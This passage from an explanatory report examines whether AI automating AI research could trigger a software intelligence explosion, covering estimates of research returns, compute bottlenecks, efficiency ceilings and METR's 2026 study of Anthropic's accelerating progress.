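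### What could make a lead last

Secrecy protects some methods better than others. Users can see that a model reasons before it answers, but they can't tell from its answers which optimiser or data mixture the developer used. A company can protect even visible abilities by not releasing the model, so that rivals can't distil it or learn what is possible, but it loses sales by doing so. When the leading company withholds a model, comparisons of released models understate its advantage.

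A lead can also survive publication if the method helps only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with scale. A rival with little compute could read how such a method works and still gain almost nothing from it until it bought more chips, so the leader's advantage would last as long as the difference in compute.

Exclusive hardware protects a leader more directly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A developer limited to the Huawei site would need methods about 14 times as efficient to match a training run of the same length that used all of Colossus 2. If efficiency triples each year, that would take almost two and a half years, and Colossus 2 may grow in the meantime. A company with more chips can also run more experiments, which should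 help it find the next method first. Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between countries, because developers can rent chips abroad or combine several sites.

Mertens and colleagues conclude in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. Their regression gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period, so it can't measure how quickly an advantage in methods fades. It does show that such advantages can be large. At threefold yearly progress, the 61-fold spread between developers would take almost four years to close, although that spread mainly concerns smaller models.

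An algorithmic lead usually shrinks, but it could grow if the leader's models sped up its own research so much that it improved faster than its rivals. This is the main threat to the usual pattern. If the leader improved tenfold a year and a rival threefold, a threefold lead would become tenfold after one year and 33-fold after two. For this to happen, the leader would have to keep its best research models to itself, because selling them would also speed up its rivals' research.

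## Can software progress continue if hardware stands still?

An AI company whose models did its research could keep improving them without buying more chips. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would look for further improvements. This becomes a "software intelligence explosion" if each round of improvement arrives faster than the last, but progress slows if ideas become harder to find too quickly. Published estimates put AI research close to the boundary between these two outcomes.

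### The threshold at r = 1

The debate centers on the returns to software research, r, defined as the percentage growth in software efficiency for each 1% growth in research input. Epoch AI explains that if the total research ever done doubles, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r, so efficiency doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2.

Let K be the total research done so far and A the efficiency of the software. In suitable units, A = K^r. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers these chips can run is proportional to A, so research accumulates at the rate

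dK/dt = c·A = c·K^r

where c is a constant. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of research, c·K^(r−1). As K increases, this growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1. Efficiency always grows r times as fast as K, so it speeds up or slows down in the same way.

Under this formula, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows one invented example on each side of the threshold, both starting with a six-month doubling.

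| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 48 |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 15 | 90 |

With r at 0.5, progress never stops, but it soon becomes very slow. With r at 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that efficiency would become infinite after 20.5 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall as the software approached its limits.

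### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2 = 1.6. If research input quadruples instead, r is 0.8.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measured input by the number of human researchers in the field. To estimate efficiency gains, they started with the eight-month halving time for language model training, which they considered too slow because it leaves out post-training. An informal estimate had the cost of running models halving every 3.6 months, which they considered too fast because it includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on about six months for both training and running. At that rate, efficiency probably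 grew faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1.

The feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run models, but most measurements concern training. Eth and Davidson assume that running and training efficiency improve at a similar pace. Image recognition offers some support for this, since the compute needed to run a model halved every 15 months and the compute needed to train one halved every 16 months.

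A newer estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling would take only 4% less time than the one before. At 0.45 it would take 2.3 times as long, and at 2.52 about a third less time.

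The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Existing estimates of r rely on a gain of about threefold a year, Anson Ho notes in the review for Epoch AI. Ho's own guess of tenfold would multiply those estimates by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. If Whitfill's objection to the threefold figure is right, the growth rate, and with it r, could be lower by a factor of up to nine.

The estimate of r also depends on how research input is measured. Counting only researchers leaves out the chips they use for experiments, and if experimental compute has grown faster than staff numbers, including it lowers r. METR's figures for the NanoGPT speedrun would give a very high r, because the work behind each gain hardly rose while efficiency doubled. But those figures come from rough guesses about hours of work on one small model.

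### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up in two stages. Soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI systems as researchers than there are leading human researchers. This would raise the pace of progress whatever r is. If r is above 1, the pace would keep rising, and AI could become dramatically more capable within months on the same chips.

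They consider their estimate of software progress conservative because it counts only efficiency gains. New abilities have done more to make AI useful than making old ones more efficient, and a single post-training method often improves performance in a particular domain more than a fivefold increase in training compute. They also expect companies to keep adding chips, which would make acceleration more likely than in their fixed-hardware analysis.

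Evidence from outside AI is less encouraging, because it suggests that fast software progress is common but not guaranteed in every field. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of many classes of algorithm, which found that almost half had barely improved on very large problems in several decades. Around a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

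Training time is another obstacle, because each new model could take months to train however quickly AI researchers found new methods. Eth and Davidson reply that better methods also shorten the time needed to train an equally good model. This fits the formula for the best length of a training run, in which that length halves if chips and methods improve twice as fast.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

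The derivation of the threshold assumed that more AI researchers produce proportionally more research. But they also need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. The table uses a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, and shows what happens when labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays the same.

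| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 2 | 266× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the actual elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, labour can replace compute fairly easily, but in the other, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, it can't.

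In the middle case, an elasticity of 1, research grows only with the square root of AI labour if the number of operations available for experiments is fixed, and r must exceed 2 for progress to speed up. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have also reduced the number of operations each experiment needs. If that number halves whenever efficiency doubles, the supply of experiments grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, and the threshold for r returns to 1. Their argument fails for ideas that researchers have to test at close to the full size of a frontier training run.

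AI researchers could also reduce the compute needed for each finding by choosing better experiments. In the middle case, halving it would make research about 1.4 times as fast. Larger reductions would speed up research more, but answering a question must require some minimum set of experiments.

### Gains that depend on more training compute

Another objection is that estimates of r seem too high because some past gains appeared only as training compute grew. In Davidson's invented example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain when researchers discover it and a fourfold gain after training compute has grown 1,000-fold. A study at the later date would credit researchers with the fourfold gain, but on constant hardware they would have had only the 1.1-fold gain.

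Davidson accepts the objection but argues that the error is small if companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, so the corrected gain is 2.5.

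Frequent measurement helps because a method's growing advantage counts only in the first comparison that includes the method. In later comparisons, both the old and the new recipe use it, so any further growth in its advantage cancels out.

Even so, a modest error matters when r is close to 1. In Davidson's example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by 24%, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. His reply also applies only to measurements that companies keep to themselves. Public estimates compare models many years apart, and Ho considers them drastically too high for this reason. For example, the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM could account for much of the measured progress.

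Henry Josephson, who worked on the experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, drew a similar conclusion in a 2025 guest article for Epoch AI. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total efficiency gain to compute-dependent advances, and he counts the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 among them. He expects an explosion to depend on how easily AI systems can find more such advances.

The 99% figure is less informative than it looks because it mostly reflects one invention. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances that Josephson's team found were the transformer and its derivatives. DeepSeek-V3 also shows how much a developer can do with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B.

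Davidson had argued that researchers can find such advances by extrapolating from small experiments, since progress hadn't slowed as frontier training runs became rarer. Josephson answered that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago, and possibly enough to reveal which methods will work at scale. If so, the argument supports Davidson as much as Josephson, because a company that already owns that many chips could keep running such experiments after it stopped buying more.

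Ho sees two other ways around the limit. AI researchers might find many methods that help at any scale, or they might improve the training data, including the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Ho suspects the first is hard, because people would otherwise have found more such methods already. Overall, Ho leans against an explosion but doesn't rule one out.

### The ceiling on efficiency

Efficiency can't rise forever, because training and running a model will always take some computation. This ceiling mainly determines how far an explosion could go, and has less effect on whether one starts. In the earlier example with r at 2, efficiency would rise 1,000-fold in 19.8 months and a millionfold in 20.5. If the ceiling were only eight times the starting efficiency, it would be reached after 13 months.

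Any estimate of where the ceiling lies is guesswork. Ho gives about a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude within a year of AI taking over AI research, which implies that Ho thinks the ceiling could be at least 100,000 times the efficiency at that time. But a low ceiling is only one of several possible reasons why software might not improve that much within the year.

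### More researchers or better ones?

Using a single value of r assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that it can do at all.

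Both have to improve for progress to keep speeding up. If only efficiency improves, humans hold up the work by doing the tasks that AI can't. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With unlimited AI labour, research output could rise by a factor of at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. At that value, output can rise at most about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, leaving less compute for each.

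Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and the lower of the two decides the outcome. Tadepalli estimated r for capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate for capability was 3.45, far above the 1.07 for efficiency, though its interval ran from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations that covered the uncertainty in every input.

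An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so it can't capture the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Including that bottleneck would probably lower the 49% figure, which is not an overall probability.

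Other economists have used simpler models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill, Tom Cunningham and seven other economists, presents a series of models of how AI may speed up AI research and examines when the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself (introduced in METR, 2026). Tadepalli describes a related model, by Cunningham and Shetty, that compares research to picking apples. AI can pick every apple up to a certain height, and capability gains raise that height. The model treats AI labour as abundant, so it has no equivalent of the efficiency limit that Tadepalli finds most likely to bind.

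### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside a company that already uses AI for much of its research. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, compute use by area, and about 15 interviews with staff. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

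METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8).

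Unreleased models account for part of the measured acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. If the index dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of their training, the comparison exaggerates the acceleration, as it does on Anthropic's loss curve.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so if the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 without AI's help. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted.

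Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. METR could still publish its conclusions freely, and McCandlish agreed with many of them.

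METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low, because further automation may already be raising the pace. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would block progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

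Most importantly, Anthropic's compute kept growing during the study, even if its growth did not speed up. The study is therefore evidence that AI can speed up research while new chips keep arriving, but it is much weaker evidence about whether r is above 1.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, thinks the finding implies a very large effect on individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if effective compute grows twice as fast as before while training compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. The required speed-up in methods is

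2 + (growth rate of compute)/(growth rate of software efficiency)

When compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold, this is 2 + ln 5/ln 10 = 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, with an elasticity of 1. Doubling or tripling the pace of discovery with labour alone then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Cotra writes that if capabilities keep feeding back into research, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

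The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could speed up discovery 2.7 times. So if AI labour caused the acceleration, that is evidence against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck, unless much of the speedup came from better-chosen experiments.

Cotra notes that the result is close to what Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts their average estimate at about 12 times their productivity without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. The agreement adds little support because the estimates came from informal Slack polls. METR considers them very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

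Code output suggests a lower minimum. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have made each researcher more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

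### Could reinforcement learning explain the change?

The acceleration could also come from the expansion of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that capability scores jumped once with the arrival of reasoning models, then rose two to three times as fast for those models as for others. This speedup is about as large as the one at Anthropic. However, several other accelerating curves also fit Epoch AI's data well, so the data can't establish a precise rate or cause.

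If this explanation is right, the faster pace may not last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute at answer time typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base, and Ord expects further ones to become impractical soon.

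METR's finding on training compute counts against a simple version of this account, since METR saw compute figures for both reinforcement learning and pretraining. But a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster. The timing fits only partly, because the first reasoning models appeared about a year before the break at Anthropic, although developers were still expanding this kind of training in 2025.

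The two explanations also overlap, because AI can write the tasks and code that reinforcement learning needs. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Anthropic's index mostly measures such tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks of this kind overstate progress on real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. AI may therefore be speeding up progress on measurable tasks more than on the messier parts of research, which would also have to improve before AI could sustain the acceleration on its own.
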